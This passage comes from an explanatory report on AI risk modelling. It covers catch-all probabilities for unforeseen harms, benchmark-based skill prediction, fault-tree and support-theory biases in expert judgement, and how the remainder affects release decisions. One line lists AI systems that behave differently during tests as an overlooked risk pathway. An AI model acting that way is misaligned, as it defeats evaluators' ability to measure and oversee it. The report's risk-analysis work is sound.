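The second approach starts from benchmark scores. Benchmarks that seem to test different skills rank AI systems in a similar order. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. The correlation was almost as high between benchmarks in different categories (0.68) as within a category (0.79).

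Researchers summarise this pattern with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted average of the scores that accounts for the most variation between systems. If all scores rose and fell together, this average, called the first component, would account for all of the variation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first component typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in human intelligence tests.

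For language models, the share depends on which benchmarks and AI systems the analysis includes. Krakauer used five tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used twelve benchmarks from a single leaderboard, including four that imitate paid work. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers the most AI systems. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* draws on the data behind an index of 39 benchmarks.

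| Analysis | AI systems | Benchmarks | Share of variation in the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Up to 39 | About 50% |

The general factor also looked weaker in an earlier analysis. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three factors, for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, which accounted for 33, 31 and 17 percent of the variation. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) found that a few components accounted for most of the variation among 77 models.

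Part of the general factor reflects the passage of time, because newer systems tend to be better at everything. When Zhu removed the trend with release date, the first factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, although the sample was too small to rule out no change. Krakauer found that the first component's share on four benchmarks fell from 92 percent for systems released in 2023 and early 2024 to 64 percent for those released from September 2024, when models trained to reason step by step appeared. The later group had only four systems, so this is only a hint. A modeller can therefore predict more confidently that next year's systems will be better at an untested skill than which of today's systems is best at it.

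### Turning a prediction into a leak

Zhu tested how well the scores on eleven benchmarks predict the score on the twelfth. For the four benchmarks that measure paid work, the average of the other scores explained 77 percent of the variation. The typical error was 0.47 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the usual spread of scores between systems. Using three factors instead of one average reduced the error to 0.43.

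The errors, called residuals, are what a risk model needs. Nobody can fit a prediction to a skill without any scores, but a modeller can treat the skill as if it were one more benchmark that Zhu had held out. Let m be the predicted skill, s the typical error and D the level at which the skill becomes dangerous. If the errors follow a bell curve, then:

P(skill is above D) = 1 − Φ((D − m)/s)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Multiplying the result by the probabilities of misuse (0.4) and harm (0.1) invented earlier gives a leak that rises with general capability. The table uses assumed values of 2 standard deviations above the average system for D and 0.474 for s. The last column adds the leak to the running example's known risk of 0.0199.

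| Predicted skill | Probability that it is dangerous | Leak | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0008 | 0.00003 | 0.0199 |
| 1.0 | 0.017 | 0.0007 | 0.0206 |
| 1.5 | 0.146 | 0.0058 | 0.0256 |
| 2.0 | 0.500 | 0.0200 | 0.0395 |

Only the most capable system exceeds the risk threshold of 0.03. The leak is almost zero for weak systems and rises steeply as the predicted skill approaches the dangerous level. The leak rises only from 0.002 to 0.010 under the simpler formula that ties it to general capability.

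The result is sensitive to s. If the untested skill follows the general factor less closely and s is 0.8, a system with a predicted skill of 1.0 has a 0.106 chance of being dangerous, about six times the value in the table. There are good reasons to expect a larger s. Zhu's predictors for one benchmark of paid work included the other three, but an unmeasured capability may have no similar test to predict it from. Coordination among hundreds of agents, for example, has little in common with any of the twelve benchmarks. Developers also try to improve the skills that have benchmarks.

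The table also covers only one skill. The chance that at least one of several skills is dangerous is higher. For ten independent skills at 0.017 each, it is about 0.16, and nobody knows how many skills to include.

### Skills that depart from the trend

The residuals are partly systematic. After the general factor, Epoch AI found a smaller second component that combines strong performance on agentic tasks with weak performance on vision and mathematics. The five systems that scored highest on it were all Claude models from Anthropic, hence the name "Claudiness". Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude were better at software engineering than their general index would predict. The weakness in mathematics may be fading, since the gap was less than one point for two recent models. A modeller can use a pattern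 like this to adjust the prediction for a developer's next system, as long as the developer's priorities stay the same.

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In the "deep" explanation, one underlying ability drives performance on all tasks, so a system with high scores would probably be good at untested dangerous tasks too. In the "contingent" explanation, developers improve many separate skills at once because customers want them all. A dangerous skill that no customer wants could then lag far behind the measured ones, unless training for something else happened to produce it. Claudiness is weak evidence for the contingent explanation. Epoch AI suggests testing which explanation is right with an unusual benchmark that developers have not trained for.

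In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and found the model about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Both leads are measured against the past trend in cyber scores alone, so they may partly reflect general improvement rather than a gain specific to cyber. A modeller who had extended the cyber trend would still have underestimated Mythos Preview's cyber skills.

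Existing tests did not reveal the full size of the jump. Mythos Preview almost reached the maximum score on Cybench, one of the two indicators in SaferAI's risk models, and scores on many of the other benchmarks first used to compare it with GPT-5.5 were also close to the maximum. Harder tests, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, later made the difference clear. A benchmark's maximum score limits how large a residual can be, so saturated tests make s look too small.

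The evidence was clear only for developing exploits, that is, turning a known vulnerability into an attack. The best systems had saturated every benchmark Epoch AI knew of for finding vulnerabilities in source code, so it looked at the number of serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 organisations. This was 142 percent above the 2025 average in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for this work, so the organisations may have found more because they searched more. In curl, a heavily checked code library, the model found only one minor vulnerability. A modeller can thus have very different evidence about whether the prediction was right for two closely related skills.

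### From a new finding to a probability of harm

Neither approach gives the catch-all probability that a risk model needs. The Good–Turing estimate is the probability that the next observation is new, and most new findings are harmless. Suppose the red team's 200 findings came from 10,000 test sessions. The chance that a session produces a new kind of finding is then 12/10,000 = 0.0012. If users run a million comparable sessions in the year after release, about 1,200 will produce behaviour the red team never saw.

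The risk depends on how often such behaviour leads to the stated harm. If it does so once in a million cases, the remainder is about 0.0012 and the total risk in the running example is 0.0211. If it does so once in 100,000 cases, the remainder is about 0.012 and the total is 0.0316, which is over the threshold. The red team cannot tell from its records which rate is right, because both are far too low to show up in 200 findings.

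Frequencies from tests also need adjusting for how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of harmful requests that a system fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8 percent of test requests about self-harm and 84.8 percent of those for sexual content. Self-harm made up 0.05 percent of real conversations and sexual content 5.93 percent. The expected rates of unrefused requests per conversation are therefore 0.000011 for self-harm and 0.0090 for sexual content, about 800 times higher. (The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, but its inputs give 0.0090.) A tester cannot make this adjustment for a kind of request that nobody has identified, and even the adjusted rate leaves out how serious the consequences are.

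Benchmark scores can be used to predict how skilled a system is likely to be, but the modeller has to choose D, the level at which the skill becomes dangerous. In the table, a system with a predicted skill of 1.5 has a total risk of 0.0256 and passes. If D is 1.75 standard deviations above average instead of 2, the system's chance of being dangerous rises from 0.146 to about 0.30, its total risk rises to 0.0316, and it fails. Benchmarks cannot determine D for a skill that nobody has tested, and they do not provide the probabilities of misuse and harm either.

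## Can experts estimate the remainder?

Experts have to use judgement to estimate the parts of a catch-all probability that benchmark scores and counts of rare findings don't cover, such as how often an unfamiliar behaviour leads to the stated harm. Their estimates can be meaningful in three senses. A set of probabilities is *coherent* if it obeys the rules of probability, so that the parts of a risk add up to the whole. It is *calibrated* if events that an expert considers 20 percent likely happen about 20 percent of the time. It is *useful* if it helps a decision-maker tell apart cases that call for different decisions. An expert who gave every AI system a remainder of 0.01 could be coherent, and even calibrated, without helping anyone distinguish a dangerous system from a safe one.

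### Why a car won't start

*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) is the best-known test of how people judge a remainder. College students saw a fault tree for a car that will not start, with six named branches, such as battery and fuel problems, and a seventh called "all other problems". They imagined 100 trips delayed because a car would not start, and estimated how many of the delays were due to each branch. Their answers had to add up to 100.

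Two other groups saw pruned trees, each with three of the six named branches missing. Both groups received a warning that the named categories probably did not cover every possibility. If these students had fully allowed for the missing branches, their figure for "all other problems" would have equalled the sum of the full-tree group's figures for "all other problems" and the three missing branches.

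| Delays per 100 | Full tree | First pruned tree | Second pruned tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 |
| Ignition | 14.4 | – | 34.3 |
| Fuel | 19.3 | 30.9 | – |
| Other engine problems | 7.6 | 11.6 | – |
| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| *"All other problems" with full allowance* | 7.8 | 46.8 | 61.1 |

In the first pruned group, students assigned "all other problems" only 6.2 of the 39 delays that belonged to the missing branches. They answered almost as if starting, ignition and mischief problems did not exist. If we delete those branches from the full-tree answers and scale the rest up to 100, "all other problems" comes to 12.8, close to the 14.0 they gave. The second group did a little better, but still gave only about a third of the correct amount.

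*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience were "almost as insensitive" to the missing branches as the students. The mechanics gave "all other problems" about half of what they should have.

In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also gave a lower total probability that a car would fail to start than people who saw the full tree did. An expert who studies a developer's incomplete list of pathways before estimating the total risk may likewise estimate it too low.

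In the running example, suppose experts see the three listed pathways and judge that 20 out of 100 incidents would happen some other way. The total risk is then about 0.0199/0.8 = 0.025, which is below the threshold of 0.03, so the system passes. If the experts underestimate "other" as much as the mechanics did, the correct share is 40 out of 100, the total risk is about 0.033, and the system fails.

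This correction is only an illustration. Fischhoff and colleagues compared groups of people with one another, not with repair records, so the results show that the answers were incoherent but not which group was closer to the truth. The researchers also knew which branches they had removed, but nobody has a full tree of dangerous AI capabilities to compare with a developer's list. Experts may also find it harder to allow for a capability nobody has imagined than for a flat battery.

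### Forgotten causes and blurred categories

Later researchers proposed three explanations for this bias, each suggesting a different remedy. The original explanation was *availability*, the tendency to judge something as likely if examples come easily to mind. An unlisted cause is harder to think of, so it seems rarer. In 1988, Dubé-Rioux and Russo found the bias among professional managers and attributed much of it to availability.

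In the same year, Hirt and Castellan argued that the categories were ambiguous. Someone who remembers a corroded ignition cable as a possible cause but sees no ignition branch may count it under "battery". Their estimate for "battery" then rises because the category has become wider.

The third explanation, credibility, is that people may reasonably assume whoever drew the tree included the most important causes, because leaving half of all failures under "other" would look incompetent.

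Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, ran an experiment to separate these explanations. They varied how credible the tree's cover story was, had people generate causes themselves to measure availability, and had people sort causes into branches to measure ambiguity. Availability was a broad threat to likelihood estimates, and ambiguity added to the problem where the designers could not remove it. Credibility explained none of the shortfall, although people had clear expectations of what a credible tree looks like.

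In an AI risk model, ambiguous pathways are easier to fix than missing ones. If experts count an attack by hundreds of cooperating agents under "malware", their malware estimate will include part of the remainder, and adding a separate catch-all will count that part twice. The modellers can prevent this by defining what belongs to each pathway and asking the experts to sort some examples before they give estimates. Clear definitions do not help experts think of missing pathways, though.

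*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* describes experiments in which people who knew more about a subject were more accurate than people who knew less, though both groups failed to allow fully for missing branches.

The number of categories may also matter. In other experiments, people seemed to start by giving each listed category an equal share and then adjust too little. Domain knowledge reduced this bias, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it. Going from seven categories to four raises an equal share from 14.3 to 25 percent, a factor of 1.75. The estimate for "all other problems" rose by a factor of 1.8 in the first pruned group, which fits this explanation, but by 2.9 in the second, which does not.

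If experts start from equal shares, a modeller can change their estimate of the remainder by regrouping the listed pathways. With three pathways and "other", each category starts at 25 percent. If the modeller merges two of the pathways, "other" starts at 33 percent, although the list still covers the same attacks.

### Support theory

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a more general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). In their theory, people judge the probability of a description of an event, not of the event itself, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description A has some *support*, s(A), which is how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability that A is true rather than its alternative B is:

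P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Listing the parts of A, which psychologists call *unpacking*, usually increases A's support because it reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked or makes them more vivid. Suppose the listed pathways have a support of 4 and "some other pathway" has a support of 1, so the judged share of "other" is 1/5 = 0.20. If someone unpacks "other" into three kinds of attack with a support of 0.6 each, its support rises to 1.8 and its share to 1.8/5.8 = 0.31, even though the expert has learned nothing new about the AI system.

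Tversky and Koehler tested the theory by asking students how likely various causes of death were. One group put the probability that a death had a natural cause at 58 percent. Another group judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and these estimates added up to 73 percent. For unnatural causes, the single estimate was 32 percent and the separate estimates added up to 53 percent.

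Unpacking made one of these estimates more accurate and the other less so. About 92 percent of deaths had natural causes, so the sum of 73 percent was closer than 58 percent. Only about 8 percent had unnatural causes, so 53 percent was even further off than 32 percent. A modeller who unpacks the remainder can therefore expect a higher estimate, but it may not be more accurate.

The wording of the question also matters. When students estimated how many deaths out of 100 had each cause, the estimates for specific unnatural causes added up to 36 percent more than the estimate for unnatural causes overall. When students gave probabilities instead, the excess was 66 percent. Experts may therefore answer more coherently when asked how many of the next 100 serious incidents will be of an unlisted kind than when asked for the probability of an unlisted incident.

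Unpacking can also push the estimated risk down. A modeller who divides an attack into steps that must all succeed is listing the ways it can fail, which makes failure seem more likely. Suppose an expert gives an attacker a 0.2 chance of getting past the defences. Asked about four necessary steps, the same expert might give each a seemingly generous 0.6 chance, but the product is only 0.13. If the modeller instead lists three independent routes and the expert gives each a 0.1 chance, the combined probability is 0.27, about double the four-step estimate for the same event.

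### Overconfidence

Coherent probabilities can still be badly wrong. Slovic and colleagues asked people which of two causes of death was more common and what odds they would give on their answer. When people gave odds of 100 to 1, they should have been right 99 percent of the time but were right only 73 percent. When they gave odds of a million to one or more, they were right 90 percent of the time, which would have justified odds of 9 to 1. A 20-minute lecture on probability and calibration improved the answers somewhat, but 17 percent of those with odds of at least 50 to 1 were still wrong.

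People also choose ranges that are too narrow. When they are 98 percent sure that a range contains the true value, the value should fall outside it 2 percent of the time. In experiments with many kinds of people and questions, it fell outside 20 to 50 percent of the time. Experts make the same mistake. In one study, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range that was supposed to have an even chance of containing the answer, but none of the seven ranges contained it.

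The history of physics is a better test because the experts were measuring the quantity themselves. In 1986 Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared past measurements of physical constants with later, more accurate values and found that the physicists had often stated uncertainties that were too small. In 1941, for example, Raymond Birge recommended a value for the speed of light of 299,776 kilometres per second, plus or minus 4. The true value is about 299,792, so his error was about four times the stated uncertainty.

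A physicist measuring a constant can calculate the uncertainty due to known sources of error, just as an AI modeller can calculate the known risk, but the calculation leaves out any unrecognised fault in the apparatus. Physicists had an advantage that AI modellers lack, because other laboratories repeated the measurements with different equipment and the disagreement between their results revealed the hidden errors.

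Overconfident experts can overestimate a risk as well as underestimate it. Slovic and colleagues found that people overestimated rare and dramatic causes of death, such as tornadoes and botulism, and underestimated common, unspectacular ones. They also warn that merely discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem more likely, whatever the evidence. Experts questioned soon after the attack on Hugging Face might therefore overestimate the risk from cooperating agents and neglect less dramatic dangers. A modeller could check for this by asking the same experts again several months later, provided no important new evidence had appeared.

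### Broad or narrow questions?

If a number depends so much on how the modeller divides the question, it might be better not to divide it. In a public exchange with Jakub Kryś of SaferAI about the organisation's cyber risk models, AI safety researcher Fabien Roger said he suspected that SaferAI would get better estimates by showing experts everything known about an AI system and asking directly how much damage it would cause in a year. He thought this was especially likely when experts had information about a system beyond its benchmark scores, and he doubted that anyone could learn much about Claude Mythos Preview's likely impact from its scores.

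Kryś replied that experts in SaferAI's workshops had found narrow questions easier to think about, and that the answers were easier to combine. He cited a textbook on elicitation that refers to several studies in which dividing a question improved the answers, but he acknowledged that these studies date from the 1980s and 1990s and may not apply to AI risk. SaferAI may also lose any benefit of better individual estimates when it combines them in a simplified model.

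Roger did not think easier agreement was a good reason to ask narrow questions. If experts agree about every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps combine, and the organisers have hidden that disagreement by choosing how to combine them.

Kryś answered that experts may disagree about the total only because they imagine different scenarios, and that narrow questions prevent this. But in a methodology paper, his colleagues Murray et al. write that experts who estimate narrow steps may each picture a different mechanism, so that the combined result matches no coherent scenario. A broad question avoids this because everyone estimates the same outcome, whatever route they imagine.

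A question about "ransomware damage next year" may leave the target or the type of attacker unclear. Even if a question about stealing a password is precise, one expert may imagine a phishing email and another a data leak. Modellers can fix an unclear question by specifying the outcome more carefully. To get experts to consider the same routes, they have to list more of them, and they will inevitably miss some.

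Roger's strongest argument concerns what he calls crucial considerations, each of which could change the total dramatically. For example, attacks might multiply once criminals find them profitable, defenders might spend more in response, governments might intervene, and language models might enable new kinds of attack. SaferAI's models leave out these effects. Kryś agreed that treating the situation as static was probably their biggest drawback, but doubted that experts would handle such effects any better in their heads.

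New kinds of attack belong to the remainder, and only a broad question lets an expert include them. But the expert still has to remember to do so, and the students who saw pruned trees gave lower estimates of the total. With the narrow method, a reviewer can see which step most affects the result and dispute it. This helps in choosing safeguards but does little to show what was left out.

Nobody in the exchange could cite a direct comparison of the two methods for AI risk. SaferAI hopes to use both and check its detailed models against broad estimates, but has lacked the time and the money to pay experts. Estimating one scenario in detail took it eight weeks and cost $10,000. Each expert answers a broad question with a single number, so adding such a question to a study that already has a panel would cost little.

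### Published catch-all numbers

A few people have published probabilities for dangers they cannot name. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the total risk of an existential catastrophe, an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, at about 1 in 6 over the next hundred years. He also gave separate figures for the main sources of that risk.

| Source | Ord's estimate |
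|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 each |

Ord argues for giving unforeseen risks a number by imagining that scientists in 1930 were asked to list the dangers of the following century. They would have missed most of the human-made risks in his book. This is a good argument for a number above zero, but it does not favour Ord's 1 in 30 over 1 in 100. Ord warns that any of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low.

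If we treat the human-made risks Ord names as independent, they combine to about 0.15. Unforeseen risks add 0.033, so the margin ratio (the remainder divided by the known risk) is about 0.22. Most of the ratios Benjamin and colleagues found for rockets and reactors were 2 or more. Ord's ratio is not directly comparable with these because he did not calculate the known risk from a detailed model. His figure of 1 in 10 for AI is a broad judgement that already covers disasters for which he lists no pathway. A catch-all added to broad estimates should therefore be smaller than one added to detailed calculations.

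The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides another way to estimate a remainder. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts about threats to humanity by 2100. Participants estimated the total probability of human extinction and of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years. They also estimated the probabilities of these outcomes from particular causes. The table combines the median estimates for AI, nuclear war and engineered pathogens, treating these risks as independent. The last column uses Everett and Dezfuli's formula for unknown causes to calculate the remainder, which is the additional independent risk needed to raise the combined figure to the median total.

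| Group and outcome | Three causes combined | Total | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, extinction | 0.46% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Experts, extinction | 4.5% | 6% | 1.6% |
| Superforecasters, catastrophe | 6.8% | 9% | 2.4% |
| Experts, catastrophe | 21.5% | 20% | Below zero |

No coherent person could give the estimates in the last row, since three causes cannot be more likely than all causes together. Each expert may still have been coherent, because medians do not have to add up and different specialists answered the questions about different causes. The amount left over also includes natural pandemics, asteroids and other familiar dangers, so it does not estimate unknown dangers alone. To measure the remainder properly, researchers would have to subtract each person's estimates for the listed causes from that person's total, and ask separately about causes that are not on the list.

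The tournament also suggests that we can't rely on discussion to settle disagreements between forecasters. Its participants exchanged arguments for months and had incentives to persuade one another, but the experts' median probability of extinction from AI was still 3 percent, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38 percent.

### How forecasts about AI have fared

Nobody can score these long-term forecasts yet, but the tournament also included questions about the next few years. The Forecasting Research Institute checked those in 2025 and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad that July. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance of happening by 2025, and the AI experts 8.6 percent. Across four questions about AI performance, including that one, the superforecasters had given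 the actual results an average probability of 9.7 percent and the experts 24.6 percent.

Four related questions are too few to measure calibration, because a single misjudgement about the pace of AI affects the answers to all of them. The shared error still matters for a catch-all probability, because forecasters who underestimate how fast known skills will develop will probably do the same for unknown ones.

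In another study in 2025, the institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters to estimate the yearly probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The experts' median estimate was 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if AI could match a team of leading virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most experts did not expect AI to do so until after 2030, but tests in the spring of 2025 suggested that an AI system already had.

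Forecasters have underestimated how well AI systems would do on tests, but at least once they overestimated how much those systems would help people with physical work. In the laboratory trial described earlier, they expected far more beginners to succeed with AI than actually did.

When a catch-all is built from stages, experts may put the probability that a dangerous capability exists too low and the probability that it leads to harm too high. These errors might partly cancel out when the probabilities are multiplied, but one laboratory trial is not enough evidence to rely on this. Asking about each stage separately and correcting each estimate as evidence arrives would be safer.

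### Asking for the total first

Seeing an incomplete list of pathways lowers people's estimates of the total risk, so a modeller should ask experts for the total before showing them the list. Each expert would read a description of the AI system and a precise definition of the harm, then privately estimate the yearly probability that the system contributes to that harm. The modeller would then subtract the known risk from each expert's total, using the formula from Everett and Dezfuli.

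Subtracting the known risk from an uncertain total magnifies the relative uncertainty. Suppose the panel's best estimate of the total is 0.05, but the experts consider anything from 0.025 to 0.10 plausible. If the known risk is 0.0199, the remainder is about 0.031, and its plausible range is 0.005 to 0.082, a sixteenfold range compared with a fourfold range for the total.

The decision may not require such a precise estimate. In this example, the system fails if the remainder is above about 0.0103. If nearly every expert's estimate is above that value, how far above hardly matters to the decision. If the estimates fall on both sides of it, the panel has not settled whether the system fails, however carefully the modeller averages them.

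A modeller can also measure how much the list distorts the answers by repeating the fault-tree experiment with the panel. Suppose experts who see all three pathways assign 40, 24 and 16 of every 100 incidents to them and 20 to "other". A second group, chosen at random, sees only the first two pathways, so it should assign 36 to "other" (the original 20 plus the missing pathway's 16). If it assigns 24, it has added only a quarter of the missing pathway's share to "other".

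This result means the panel's estimate for "other" is probably too low, but the modeller can't use it to work out how to correct the estimate for pathways that nobody knows. The test requires only a second version of the questionnaire. With small panels, the difference could be due to chance, so SaferAI's nine experts would be too few to split this way.

### Helping experts think of what is missing

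The margin ratios from spaceflight can give experts a starting point. They would look at how far earlier risk models underestimated the risk of accidents, then judge where the AI system falls in that range. This shifts their attention from the details of the list to the track record of similar lists.

Experts may give estimates too close to the ratios they are shown. Slovic and colleagues cite Tversky and Kahneman's explanation that overly narrow ranges come from *anchoring*, which means starting from one number and adjusting too little. A modeller can reduce the problem by collecting a private estimate from each expert before showing the ratios. The modeller could also show half of the panel a rocket with a ratio of 0 and the other half one with a ratio of 9. If the two halves give very different answers, the estimates depend more on the example than on the experts' knowledge of AI.

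Another approach is to prompt experts with the kinds of pathway that people usually overlook. Slovic and colleagues list common oversights in technical risk assessments, such as human error, a single cause that disables several safeguards at once, and people's reactions to safety measures. A similar list for AI could include unfamiliar attackers, combinations of skills, cooperation between agents, and systems that behave differently during tests. These prompts address availability, which Russo and Kolzow found to be the broadest problem.

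Prompts can also mislead experts. According to support theory, each extra category tends to raise the estimate, whether or not it represents a serious danger. Asking for too many examples may have the opposite effect. In a 1991 experiment, people asked to recall twelve times they had been assertive rated themselves as less assertive than those asked for six. Finding twelve examples was hard, and they took the difficulty as a sign that there were few. An expert who struggles to list ten missing pathways may likewise conclude that few are missing.

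The modeller should ask the expert for a few examples of pathways the remainder might include, and publish the expert's estimates from before and after. If the expert raises the estimate after thinking of a specific pathway, that pathway belongs on the list with its own probability. If the estimate rises although the expert has thought of nothing new, the request for examples probably caused the increase.

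### Questions with a checkable answer

None of these procedures tests calibration, because nobody can observe the remainder directly. A developer can instead ask about discoveries that would reveal part of it. One such question is "Within twelve months, will a named evaluation organisation document a dangerous capability in this AI system that is not on the attached list?" The question needs a fixed list, a definition of "dangerous" and an independent judge. Without a fixed list, the developer could add the capability after its discovery and claim that the list had already covered it.

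The judge can then give each forecast a *Brier score*, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result. The result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. If the organisation documents such a capability, an expert who said 0.6 scores 0.16 and one who said 0.1 scores 0.81. One question is weak evidence of either expert's accuracy, but a panel could answer twenty questions about different AI systems and fields.

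Twenty independent forecasts of whether a capability will be discovered would be enough to expose a large error. Suppose an expert gives each discovery a probability of 0.1, but the true probability is 0.3. The expert expects two discoveries, but the chance of seeing two or fewer is less than 4 percent. Twenty forecasts of catastrophic harm would reveal much less. If an expert gives each harm a yearly probability of 0.01 and the true figure is 0.05, there is still a 36 percent chance that none of them happens in a year. Experts can therefore build a track record in forecasting capability discoveries much sooner than in forecasting the harm that might follow.

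The answer also depends on how hard anyone looks. Suppose the developer believes the system has an unnamed dangerous capability with probability 0.3, as in the earlier example, and that evaluators would document it within a year with probability 0.5 if it exists. The developer should then forecast a discovery within the year with probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. If the year passes without one, Bayes' theorem lowers the probability that the capability exists to (0.3 × 0.5)/0.85 ≈ 0.18. With the earlier values for misuse and harm, the total risk falls from 0.0316 to 0.0268, and the system would pass.

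If the evaluators had a 0.1 chance of finding it, the same quiet year lowers the probability only to 0.28. The total is then 0.0308, and the system still fails. The developer can estimate the evaluators' chance of success by asking them to look for capabilities that it knows about but has not disclosed to them. They will probably do worse at finding a capability that nobody has imagined, so the estimate would be optimistic.

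## How should the remainder count in a decision to release a model?

Experts can narrow the range of plausible values for the remainder, but the decision to release the system can still depend on how the developer accounts for the remainder. The table shows six calculations for the running example, using the same inputs as before, and compares each total with the risk threshold of 0.03.

| Calculation | Added to the known risk | Total | Result | What would reverse the result |
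|---|---|---|---|---|
| No catch-all | 0 | 0.0199 | Pass | Only a higher known risk |
| Leak of 0.01 | 0.0098 | 0.0297 | Pass | A leak above 0.0103 |
| Model-error term, with a 10% chance that the model is unsound | 0.0080 | 0.0279 | Pass | A risk above 0.12 if the model is unsound, instead of 0.10 |
| Margin ratio of 1 | 0.0199 | 0.040 | Fail | A ratio below about 0.5 |
| Margin ratio of 4 | 0.0795 | 0.099 | Fail | A ratio below about 0.5 |
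| Worst-case bound, with 95% confidence that the risk is at most 0.02 | 0.049 | 0.069 | Fail | Confidence of almost 99% |

The known risk leaves about 0.010 of the threshold unused. The leak and the model-error term just fit within that amount, while a margin ratio of 4 adds about eight times as much. A developer who chose the calculation after seeing the known risk could therefore get a total below or above the threshold.

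The totals measure different things. The worst-case bound is the highest risk compatible with the developer's stated confidence, so a system that fails on this bound may still be safe. The leak covers only missing pathways, while the margin ratios also cover listed pathways whose probabilities are badly wrong.

The choice of calculation matters less when the threshold is far from the known risk. All six totals would pass a threshold of 0.10, and all six would fail one of 0.015. Lowering the known risk helps with most of the calculations, but the worst-case bound cannot fall below the developer's 5 percent doubt.

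A decision-maker can add an estimate of the remainder to the known risk, reserve part of the risk threshold for it, or leave it out of the calculation and require barriers that work whatever the system can do.

### Adding a number

People can notice when a numerical prediction is wrong. Murray and colleagues give the example of a risk model that predicts a tenfold increase in damage. If damage then stays the same, analysts know they have to revise the model. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to disprove. A developer who publishes a catch-all probability can likewise check it against the record of incidents that followed unlisted pathways.

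A catch-all also affects which safeguards look best. Suppose the developer can adopt only one of two measures, and the remainder is 0.02 without either. A narrow filter would cut the probability of the first pathway from 0.010 to 0.001. Restricting access to vetted users would cut the probability of every pathway by a third, including the unlisted ones.

| Safeguard | Known risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
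| Neither | 0.0199 | 0.0395 |
| Narrow filter | 0.0110 | 0.0307 |
| Restricted access | 0.0133 | 0.0264 |

Restricted access gives the lower total risk and is the only option that passes, although the filter looks better to a developer who considers only the known risk. Restricted access remains the better choice whenever the remainder is above about 0.007. The developer can therefore choose between the safeguards using a very rough estimate of the remainder, even one too rough to settle whether the system should pass.

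The main objection to putting a number on the remainder is false precision. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety programme that refuses such numbers. Under SUBSAFE, the US Navy certifies that a submarine's hull will stay watertight and that the crew can recover from flooding. Inspectors accept only facts verifiable by observation, measurement or testing, so they reject probabilistic risk assessments, which nobody can verify. They would reject a catch-all probability of 0.01 for the same reason.

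However, engineers use probabilities for submarine hazards that have no historical record. One analysis used Bayesian methods to estimate how likely new lithium-ion batteries were to cause fires, and the results informed changes to the design. An AI developer could likewise use a catch-all probability to choose safeguards without offering it as proof that the system is safe.

Another objection is that the catch-all can dominate the total, as a leak of 0.01 does when the known risk is 0.0001. If the developer has good reason to believe the 0.01, this is useful to know, because effort should then go into searching for unlisted capabilities. If the 0.01 is arbitrary, it obscures the part of the total that is supported by evidence. The developer can avoid this problem by publishing the known risk and the catch-all separately.

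A developer can also choose a catch-all probability that gives the answer it wants. A leak of 0.010 gives a total of 0.0297, which passes, and a leak of 0.011 gives 0.0307, which fails. No evidence discussed so far could distinguish these values. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Tiers* that companies may neglect risk management if it makes them less competitive, and that this pressure is greatest for the most capable systems, which are also the riskiest. Opponents of a release may be tempted to choose a value high enough to make the model fail. The best protection is for someone other than the developer to set the method and its inputs before anyone calculates the known risk. This is only a partial solution because, as Caputo and colleagues point out, the industry may come to influence its own auditors and regulators.

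### Reserving part of the threshold

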